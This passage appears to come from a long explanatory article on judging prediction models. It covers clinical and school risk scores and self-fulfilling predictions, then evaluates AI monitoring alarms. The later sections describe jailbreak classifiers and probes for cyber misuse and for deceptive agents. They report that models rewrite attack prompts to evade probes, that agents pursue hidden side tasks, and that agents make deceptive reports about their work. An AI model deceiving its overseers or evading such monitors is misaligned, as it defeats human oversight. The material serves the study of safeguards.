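Sensitivity is less certain than the false-positive rate because it is estimated from only 100 patients, rather than 1,900. The test clearly shows that the predictions are too high, but not whether acting on them is worse than not acting for any patient. With 8,000 patients and the same results, the interval for net benefit would be half as wide and would exclude zero. Unlike with the measures in the table, a small sample tends to inflate expected calibration error.

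If the ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate the model on local patients and test the corrected version on other patients. Epic's scores need calibrating anyway because they aren't probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Doctors can't compare a score with their decision threshold until someone has worked out how often local patients with that score develop sepsis.

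A health system with several hospitals should report the results for each one. If the model beats both defaults on average but not at one hospital, the health system should correct the model for that hospital or not use it there.

### After launch

A model that passes a local test can still get worse later. Cabitza and colleagues list changes in clinical practice, diagnostic criteria, laboratory technology, patients and disease rates as causes, and they complain that few developers plan for them. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC every week and found no decline, but their study lasted less than six months.

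Monitoring should include the measures most likely to change. AUC can stay the same while the base rate falls and the alerts become harmful, as at the second hospital, so the hospital should also track the observed-to-expected ratio and the event rates among flagged and unflagged patients. The number of alerts and the average prediction can give earlier warning because they are available before the outcomes are known.

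Monthly figures vary a lot by chance. In a hospital with about 20 events a month, a perfectly calibrated model would often have an observed-to-expected ratio as low as 0.7 or as high as 1.4. Staff who recalibrated after every such month would mostly be adjusting to noise, so they should combine several months unless the change is very large. They also need to know when the laboratory, the records software or the definition of the event changed, because a sudden shift on one of those dates was probably caused by that change. Once clinicians act on the alerts, successful treatment can make the predictions look too high.

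## Finding out whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes

Even if a model passes a local test, acting on its predictions may not improve outcomes. The test measures how well the model predicts people's outcomes, but the decision to act depends on how much the action would change them. Statisticians call this change the treatment effect. It is the difference between a person's outcome with the action and the same person's outcome without it, only one of which can be observed.

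### High risk and large benefit

Suppose a school district has 300 pupils and enough tutors for 100 of them. A model sorts the pupils into three groups of 100 and assigns each pupil their group's true risk of dropping out.

| Group | Dropouts without tutoring | Dropouts with tutoring | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

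The model is perfectly calibrated, has an AUC of 0.84 and explains 39% of the variance. At a 50% threshold its net benefit is 0.20, well above that of flagging everyone or no one. Yet tutoring the high-risk group prevents only 5 dropouts. Assigning the tutoring places by lottery would prevent about 9, and tutoring the medium-risk group would prevent 20.

Net benefit is misleading here because it values all 80 true positives equally, although tutoring keeps only 5 of those pupils in school. Ranking by risk works well if the action reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If tutoring prevented a quarter of the dropouts in each group, it would prevent 20, 10 and about 1, so the high-risk pupils should be tutored first. Doctors expect roughly this pattern from cholesterol-lowering drugs. Whether the pattern holds depends on the action, so testing the forecasts cannot establish it.

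### A harmful model with a rising AUC

Using some models can harm patients and, as a result, make the models appear to perform better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre keeps the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help more.

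Suppose a centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing tumours. Six-month survival is 70% for slow-growing tumours with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, it is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. When the centre treated everyone, 600 patients survived. The model correctly predicts survival of 70% and 50% with treatment, and the centre stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 60%. Only 500 patients then survive, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

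Real doctors also withhold treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to prevent overtreatment of such patients.

Their formal result covers a model with one yes/no feature. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The argument has three steps:

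1. Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change.
2. With two groups, the AUC rises if the gap between their event rates widens and falls if it narrows.
3. The direction of the AUC therefore shows whether the affected group did better or worse.

| Treated with the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
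| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

This argument doesn't depend on the model's AUC before deployment, so a model that validated well can still do harm. In simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC even when treatment effects weren't extreme. However, few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether an untested model has already done harm.

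A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% now survive. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's event rate matches the same prediction both times, so the rate hasn't changed. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

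This claim is slightly too strong. If radiotherapy had not helped patients with fast-growing tumours either, the model would have stayed calibrated, and using it would have spared 500 people the side effects of a useless treatment. The result also applies only to events that the action can change. A tumour is already malignant or benign when a surgeon consults ADNEX, so ADNEX can stay calibrated while women avoid needless operations.

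### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients as having a 50% risk of sudden deterioration and gives the others a 5% risk. Both figures are right. Nurses respond to every flag and reduce the flagged patients' risk to 5%.

| | Flags ignored | Flags acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 5 |
| Events among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
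| PPV | 50% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Using the model prevents 45 events, but after deployment its flags look no better than random. A hospital that monitored only these statistics might switch the model off, and those 45 events would then occur.

### Performative prediction

The general theory of predictions that change what they predict is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020 and traces its roots to work on public forecasts by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model θ that people are using, and the model's average loss is

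E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining wouldn't change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once in use. Neither property guarantees good outcomes. If the cancer centre refits its model, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops to 30%, the model is calibrated again, and those patients still go without treatment. The refitted model is both stable and optimal for squared error. Its Brier score of 0.21 is better than the 0.23 that correct predictions would get if everyone had radiotherapy, because deaths in the untreated group are easier to predict.

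Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose patients have a 30% risk of an event without treatment and a 5% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. Any forecast of 20% or more lowers the risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no single forecast for all patients can be accurate. But a forecaster could give 20.1% to a random 40% of the patients and 19.9% to the rest. Overall, 20% would then have the event, as forecast, but 60% of the patients would miss out on a treatment that works.

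Telling the doctor both risks, 30% without treatment and 5% with it, would be far more useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate both. Building one requires either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a newer survey, acknowledges that many situations covered by the theory's broad definition have more practical solutions than the theory's own methods.

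### Wisconsin's early-warning system

By 2015, about half of American public schools had software to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. The system estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk.

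The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80 across about 215,000 pupils. Of the pupils it rated low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and under 70% of high-risk pupils. The predicted chances of graduating were too low, and the error was larger for white pupils, which affects the ranking more than a uniform error would. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. Schools that started with the pupils at highest predicted risk would therefore reach the white pupils in this group first.

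The researchers estimated the labels' effect with a regression discontinuity design. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a label are almost alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase from a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

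About 11% of the state's 65,000 pupils in each grade get a high-risk label. If the first estimate held for all of them, the label would produce about 340 extra graduates a year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more, so the label could be useless or very valuable. The design also can't measure the effect on pupils far from the cut-off, including those at the highest risk.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done as well by choosing pupils using only facts about their schools and districts. Dropouts are so concentrated that five schools account for 10% of the state's total. This argument depends on help working equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If the effect of help varies widely between pupils, as in the tutoring example, either method may miss the pupils who would benefit most.

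Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In one that randomised 73 schools, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but did not affect the other outcomes measured. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advising together, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the predictions.

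### Trials in hospitals

Doctors at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested alerts for patients who were likely to need intensive care. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized*, flagged patients were 5.3 times as likely as others to be transferred to intensive care. The computer sent alerts to the nurse manager on some wards but not others. The trial included 19,116 patients, and the alerts changed neither transfers nor deaths among those flagged, according to the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*.

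The hospital then tried sending alerts to its rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports that 17.8% of patients whose alerts were sent to the team were transferred, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts stayed hidden. The trial had only 571 patients, so this result is weak evidence that the alerts had no effect. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points fewer transfers with alerts to 6 percentage points more.

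*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a trial with 15,965 patients, published in 2024, in which an AI system read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. High-risk patients whose doctors got alerts received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.07, a 93% reduction, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.56, or a reduction of between 44% and 99%. The true reduction is probably smaller than 93%, since so few patients died, and the researchers don't know exactly how the alerts saved lives. Still, random assignment makes the trial much better evidence than a high AUC that acting on the predictions helps patients.

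*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found positive results in 10 of 14 randomised trials of predictive or decision-support tools. This count doesn't reflect the size of the benefits, and researchers are more likely to run trials of tools they expect to work. The less successful tools often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* mentions a recent randomised trial of a less intrusive tool, which showed staff each patient's changing risk without requiring a response. Outcomes didn't improve, but the model's AUC had been only 0.63 to 0.73, so the cause may be weak predictions rather than the display.

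A prediction helps a patient only if it changes a decision and the new decision is better. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* summarises two trials of the GRACE score, which estimates risk in people with acute heart disease. In the first, with 3,050 patients, using the score did not improve adherence to treatment guidelines. In the second, with 2,318 patients, it led to more invasive treatment, but patients were no better off after 12 months. More training in using the score might have helped in the first trial but probably not in the second.

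### What people do with predictions

Professionals often ignore predictions. *Impact of a non-return-to-work prognostic model (WORRK) on allocation to rehabilitation* describes a trial in which some clinicians saw an injured patient's estimated risk of not returning to work. The researchers expected this to send 15% more of the patients to a shorter, cheaper programme. By the end, 19% of the patients whose clinicians saw the estimate were in that programme, compared with 12% of the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

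Predicting the treatment effect doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the job programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. They may have had good reasons, such as knowing something about a jobseeker that the records left out, so one has to compare outcomes to find out whether a high override rate means people are wasting good advice.

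A low response rate also makes benefits harder to detect. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians reassessed or treated 48% of 2,906 patients with alerts within 24 hours. If a response halves a patient's risk but clinicians respond to only half of the alerts, the average risk falls by a quarter. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients.

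That study reported cardiac arrests in 1.06% of the patients who got a response and 2.07% of those who did not, or about 15 patients compared with 31. But the clinicians' behaviour determined which group each patient was in. Doctors may have responded more often to patients they could help, and patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond may have been counted as getting no response. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the patients, but only randomisation would remove the unknown ones.

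### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They use the term for systems that predict an individual's future with machine learning and base decisions about that person on the prediction, as in bail, child protection, hiring and lending. They list seven objections:

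- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, because decisions change outcomes.
- The recorded outcome often differs from the one that matters, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The people a system is used on differ from those in its training data.
- Many life outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Performance differs between groups, and technical fixes can't fully correct this.
- People have little chance to contest the decisions.
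- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They claim that these problems recur across uses, so developers should have to answer them before anyone relies on such a system. The Wisconsin results support the first objection, and the Fragile Families Challenge supports the fourth.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer had argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that some decisions need only a prediction. They contrast carrying an umbrella with performing a rain dance. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff is

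dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct value of acting, which depends on Y. For example, an umbrella is useful if it rains. The second term is the value of changing Y by acting. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so this term is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. A rain dance is useful only if it causes rain, so deciding whether to dance requires knowing whether it does. The paper's medical example is joint replacement. Patients have to live through months of recovery before they benefit, so a prediction that someone will soon die of other causes is a reason not to operate.

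This reply is sound for umbrellas and much of diagnosis, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. The size of the first term must be known from a source other than the prediction. For example, a forecast of which patients will die soon doesn't show which of the survivors would gain most from a new hip. The second term also matters in most of the cases that Wang and her co-authors discuss, because the institution is trying to change the outcome. Their objection about contesting decisions would apply even if the second term didn't matter.

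### How much evidence is enough

| Evidence | What it compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective statistics | Predictions with past outcomes | Whether the inputs will be available in time, and what acting does |
| Silent trial | Predictions with current outcomes, with the output hidden from staff | How staff respond, and what acting does |
| Before-and-after study | Outcomes before and after launch | Whether something else changed at the same time |
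| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off | The effect on everyone else |
| Randomised trial | Groups with and without the predictions | Whether the effect will hold elsewhere or last |

Before-and-after studies need no control group. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since judges began using risk scores, but they warn that wider reforms make it hard to isolate the scores' effect. Regression discontinuity is more convincing and works with any system that has a fixed cut-off. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied it to Epic's model for detecting when hospital patients are getting worse.

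Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. It assigns whole groups of patients, such as all those of one doctor, because a doctor who gets alerts about some patients may start treating the others differently. Clustering makes trials larger. With m patients per cluster and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same cluster, the required number of patients is multiplied by

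1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each patient is randomised separately, a trial needs about 11,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall in cardiac arrests from 2% to 1.5%. If whole wards of 100 patients are randomised instead, and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.02, it needs about 32,000 per group. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial, in which clusters get the system in random order until all of them have it.

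Using a model's predictions in place of measured outcomes can save money on a trial, but it can also miss a real effect. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates people's spending from phone records, partly by recognising who lives in a rich area. A cash grant doesn't move anyone to a richer area, so a model that relied only on location would show no effect even if spending rose. With the variation between and within people used in Reich's simulations, a model that captured only people's fixed characteristics would have an R² of 0.84 but give an estimated treatment effect of zero.

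Evidence short of a randomised trial is often enough to reject a model. If a silent trial shows that acting on the flags would be worse than a default policy even if every action worked as hoped, a randomised trial is unnecessary. Such evidence can also be enough to adopt a model if the action can't change the predicted event, earlier trials have measured the action's benefit in similar people, and staff already act on such results. ADNEX comes close to meeting these conditions where surgeons already use a risk estimate to plan operations.

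A randomised trial is most valuable when using a model would take an effective treatment away from some people, when nobody knows who benefits most, or when the benefit depends on busy staff responding to alerts. A trial need not be expensive if there are already too few places for everyone. A school with too few tutors for all its flagged pupils can draw lots among them and later compare the graduation rates of pupils with and without tutors. The school can also check the model's predictions against the outcomes of the pupils without tutors, since tutoring hasn't changed those outcomes.

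## Judging alarms for rare events

Companies that run AI models use automatic alarms to watch for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers are also developing alarms for models that deceive their users. Some alarms are language models that read the conversation. Others are probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Probes require very little extra computation because the model already computes those numbers.

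Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is an event. A million cases then contain 100 events and 999,900 non-events. The alarm catches 90 events and raises 9,999 false alarms, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. Acting on every alarm is justified only if the harm from a false alarm is less than 90/9,999, or about 1/111, of the benefit from catching an event.

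Other statistics make this alarm look excellent. Its AUC is (0.90 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.95. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but an alarm that never went off would be 99.99% accurate.

Whether the alarm is worth acting on depends on the action. Withholding one reply because of a false alarm annoys a harmless user, and preventing help with a weapon may well be worth 111 such false alarms. Closing the user's account is much harder to justify. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each flag, they will need about 840 hours per million cases, or more than nine hours for each event they find.

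### Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers increasingly report an alarm's sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. AUC averages sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether AI agents under pressure report honestly on what they did in tasks such as clearing out a mailbox. A probe for false reports had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 19% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%. With only 37 deceptive runs, the 95% interval for the 57% figure is about 41% to 71%.

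These false-positive rates apply to single turns, while the sensitivities apply to whole runs. If each turn of a harmless 50-turn run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of such runs would set off at least one. Anyone comparing two alarms should therefore check whether the rates are per turn, per conversation or per user.

Holding the false-positive rate fixed still doesn't account for the base rate or the harm from errors. If one case in 100 were an event, the alarm in the first example would catch 9,000 events per million cases and raise 9,900 false alarms. Acting on its flags would do more good than harm even if each false alarm did nine tenths as much harm as each catch did good.

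The relative harm of missed events and false alarms also determines which false-positive rate to choose. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the rate from 1% to 0.1% and the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. If one case in 10,000 is an event, the stricter setting avoids about 9,000 false alarms per million cases but misses 30 more events. It is better only if a missed event is less than 300 times as bad as a false alarm.

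Few developers publish how they weigh the two errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, are an exception. They chose the threshold for Google's cyberattack probes by minimising

50 × (false-positive rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed).

With a base rate of p, this is the right sum if

harm of a missed attack / harm of a false alarm = (5/50) × (1 − p)/p.

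The weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is. So even if a developer publishes its weights, readers can't work out which ratio it assumed unless it also states a base rate.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

Estimating a false-positive rate precisely requires a test that produces many false alarms. With 100 false alarms, the 95% interval extends about 20% on either side of the estimate. Getting that many takes about 100,000 harmless cases if the rate is 0.1%, and a million if it is 0.01%. A test with a tenth as many cases would produce about 10 false alarms, and the interval would run from about half the estimate to almost twice the estimate.

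Many tests are far smaller. If a system's true rate of false alarms is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless cases has a 37% chance of producing none. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), one language model raised no false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Even that result is compatible with a rate of 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

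### Adding a second check

Developers often let an alarm that uses few resources pass cases to a check that uses more, and act only if both flag the case. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages err independently, their combined sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities, and their combined false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Suppose the alarm in the first example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, is followed by a check with the same rates. Together the two stages have a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

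| Per million cases | Events caught | False alarms | PPV | Acting pays if a catch is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 111 false alarms |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% | 1.2 false alarms |
| Both, but the check repeats a tenth of the first alarm's mistakes | 81 | 1,090 | 7% | 13 false alarms |

The last row shows how sensitive the result is to shared mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, in which case the second copy adds little. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate of the whole system instead of multiplying two published rates.

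The second check also discards 9 of the 90 events that the first alarm caught. If the errors are independent, it removes 9,899 false alarms, so acting on the first alarm alone would be better if a missed event were more than 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. But a false alarm at the first stage now leads to only one extra check, so the developer can lower the first threshold and catch more events.

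### Alarms for misuse

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested alarms that Anthropic had trained to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical weapons. The model refused 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) with the alarms and 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the alarms raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions.

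If one conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt, these alarms would stop about 81 more attempts per million conversations and cause up to 3,800 extra refusals, or about 47 per attempt stopped. That would justify blocking replies if the attempts were serious, since a needless refusal does little harm compared with helping someone make a chemical weapon.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, silently ran a later, two-stage version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false ones, so it limits how high the false-positive rate can be without measuring it. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags per million requests could be correct, so the PPV could be at most 20%. If one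 in a million were harmful, the PPV could be at most 0.2%.

Blocking the reply is still reasonable at such a low flag rate because these alarms cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most flagged users may be innocent, so a single flag doesn't justify banning someone. People could review 500 flags per million requests, but probably not the 55,000 that the probe passes on.

Cyberattacks are harder to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and it missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the probe would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught. These figures support sending flagged prompts to a second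 check, and blocking them only if the attacks are very harmful. Kramár and colleagues found that letting a language model decide the least certain 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The choice of harmless cases matters just as much for the probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI. It caught 93% of the harmful passages in their test conversations. With the same settings, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless test conversations, many of them deliberately difficult, but only 0.56% of 3,217 coding sessions. A company whose customers are mostly programmers should expect a rate closer to 0.56%, while one that serves security firms should expect a rate closer to 5.4%. If one coding session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 93% of those, about 14% of its flags would be correct, which is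 enough to make human review worthwhile. If only one in 10,000 were harmful, 1.6% of its flags would be correct, and an automatic second check would make more sense.

### Probes for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a well-known deception probe, trained on a model's internal activity while the model followed instructions to be honest or to deceive. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the probe's developers reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But their published code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words), although the probe judges a whole answer by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, sensitivity on a set of role-playing scenarios fell to 73%. A separate reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*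 (2026) found 87%. The sensitivity depends on details of the threshold that the headline result leaves out.

Newer probes do better on staged tests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested them on AI agents that had been told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The best probes detected steps towards the side task with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of scenarios. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught more of these steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. However, the researchers set the threshold for that rate on the test data, so the false-positive rate on new data could be higher, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

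These results would justify using a probe to decide which agent runs a person or a stronger model should read first, but not shutting an agent down after one flag or concluding that a model is honest because the probe didn't flag it. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, 99% of flags would be false even with a sensitivity of 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Staged events and uncertain labels

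A sensitivity figure is only as reliable as the examples of the event used to measure it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions, and one trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding by reflex. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. A probe that detects these cases may not detect a model that deceives people for its own ends.

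Cooney and colleagues found evidence for this concern by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. A Goldowsky-Dill-style probe's average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.85 on models told to lie but 0.52 on these models, where guessing would give 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the examples.

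Wrong labels also limit how low a false-positive rate a test can confirm. If 1% of the answers labelled honest are really lies, a perfect alarm will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one widely used data set, and its output contradicted 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. The model may be wrong in some of these cases, but such data can't show that an alarm has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

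### Unknown base rates

Staged tests don't show how common the event is in real use. In *AgentDecept*, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for one model to 25% for another. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests deception in software work, reports rates of 2.5% and 44% for the same model, GPT-5.5, on two types of task. These rates depend on the situations the researchers designed, so a PPV calculated from a staged test can be very misleading.

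When an alarm is too weak to act on, the number of flags is also an unreliable way to count events. The alarm in the first example flags 1.0089% of cases. If its false-positive rate were 1.009% instead of 1%, it would flag about as many cases even if there were no events, and nobody can measure the rate that precisely in practice. It is better to review a random sample of the flags. Reviewers would find about nine events in 1,000 flags, which gives a rough minimum for the total because it leaves out the events the alarm missed.

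### Users who adapt

Unlike tumours, people who want to misuse a model can change their behaviour once they know about an alarm. The Gemini probe missed 8.6% of ordinary attack prompts but 42% of those that another AI model had rewritten to get past safeguards. Harmless users have no reason to adapt, so the false alarms continue while the catches decline. If the sensitivity in the first example fell from 90% to 45%, a catch would have to be worth 222 false alarms instead of 111.

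Tests on recorded attacks therefore tend to overestimate sensitivity. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on their company's model, the share that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. The test by Cunningham and colleagues is more demanding because people tried to defeat the alarm itself. They found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system was hard to beat at the time, but it doesn't give a sensitivity for a cost calculation. A developer would also need to repeat the test as attackers learn.

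## Judging an AI model's confidence in its own answers

A language model's low confidence in an answer can also serve as an alarm that the answer may be wrong and should be checked, or that the question should go to a person. This works only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which a low calibration error doesn't establish.

### Three ways to get a probability

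A language model calculates the probability that it will write each possible token next, given the text so far, and developers can sometimes read these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can also serve as the probability that B is right. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for free text, because the model can write the same answer in different ways. If it would write "12" half the time and "twelve" the other half, each has a probability of about 50%, although the answer is the same. And if the model reasons before it answers, a mistake in the reasoning can produce a wrong answer with a token probability near 100%, because the answer follows from the text already written.

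A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Which event that percentage refers to depends on the request. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tests whether AI agents give higher probabilities to feasible tasks than to blocked ones, but an agent can be right that a task is feasible and still fail at it.

Another method is to ask the same question ten times and calculate the share of responses that give the most common answer. This share estimates how likely the model is to give that answer again. A high share doesn't establish that the answer is correct, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it all ten times.

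Whichever method they use, developers have to check the numbers against known answers before anyone treats them as probabilities of being right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that calibration can worsen during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Both findings concern token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but today's models usually reason at length and often act as agents, so recent tests mostly use stated confidence.

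### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first always gives 80% confidence. The second gives 98% for 500 answers, 80% for 300 and 35% for 200, and each figure matches the percentage of answers in that group that are right. The third, which is overconfident, sorts its answers into the same three groups but gives them 99%, 97% and 95%.

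| | Constant | Graded | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.103 | 0.184 |
| Wrong answers found by checking the 200 least confident | about 40 | 130 | 130 |

The constant model has no calibration error, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't show which answers to check. The overconfident model has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, yet someone with time to check 200 answers would find over three times as many mistakes by checking its least confident answers as they would with the constant model.

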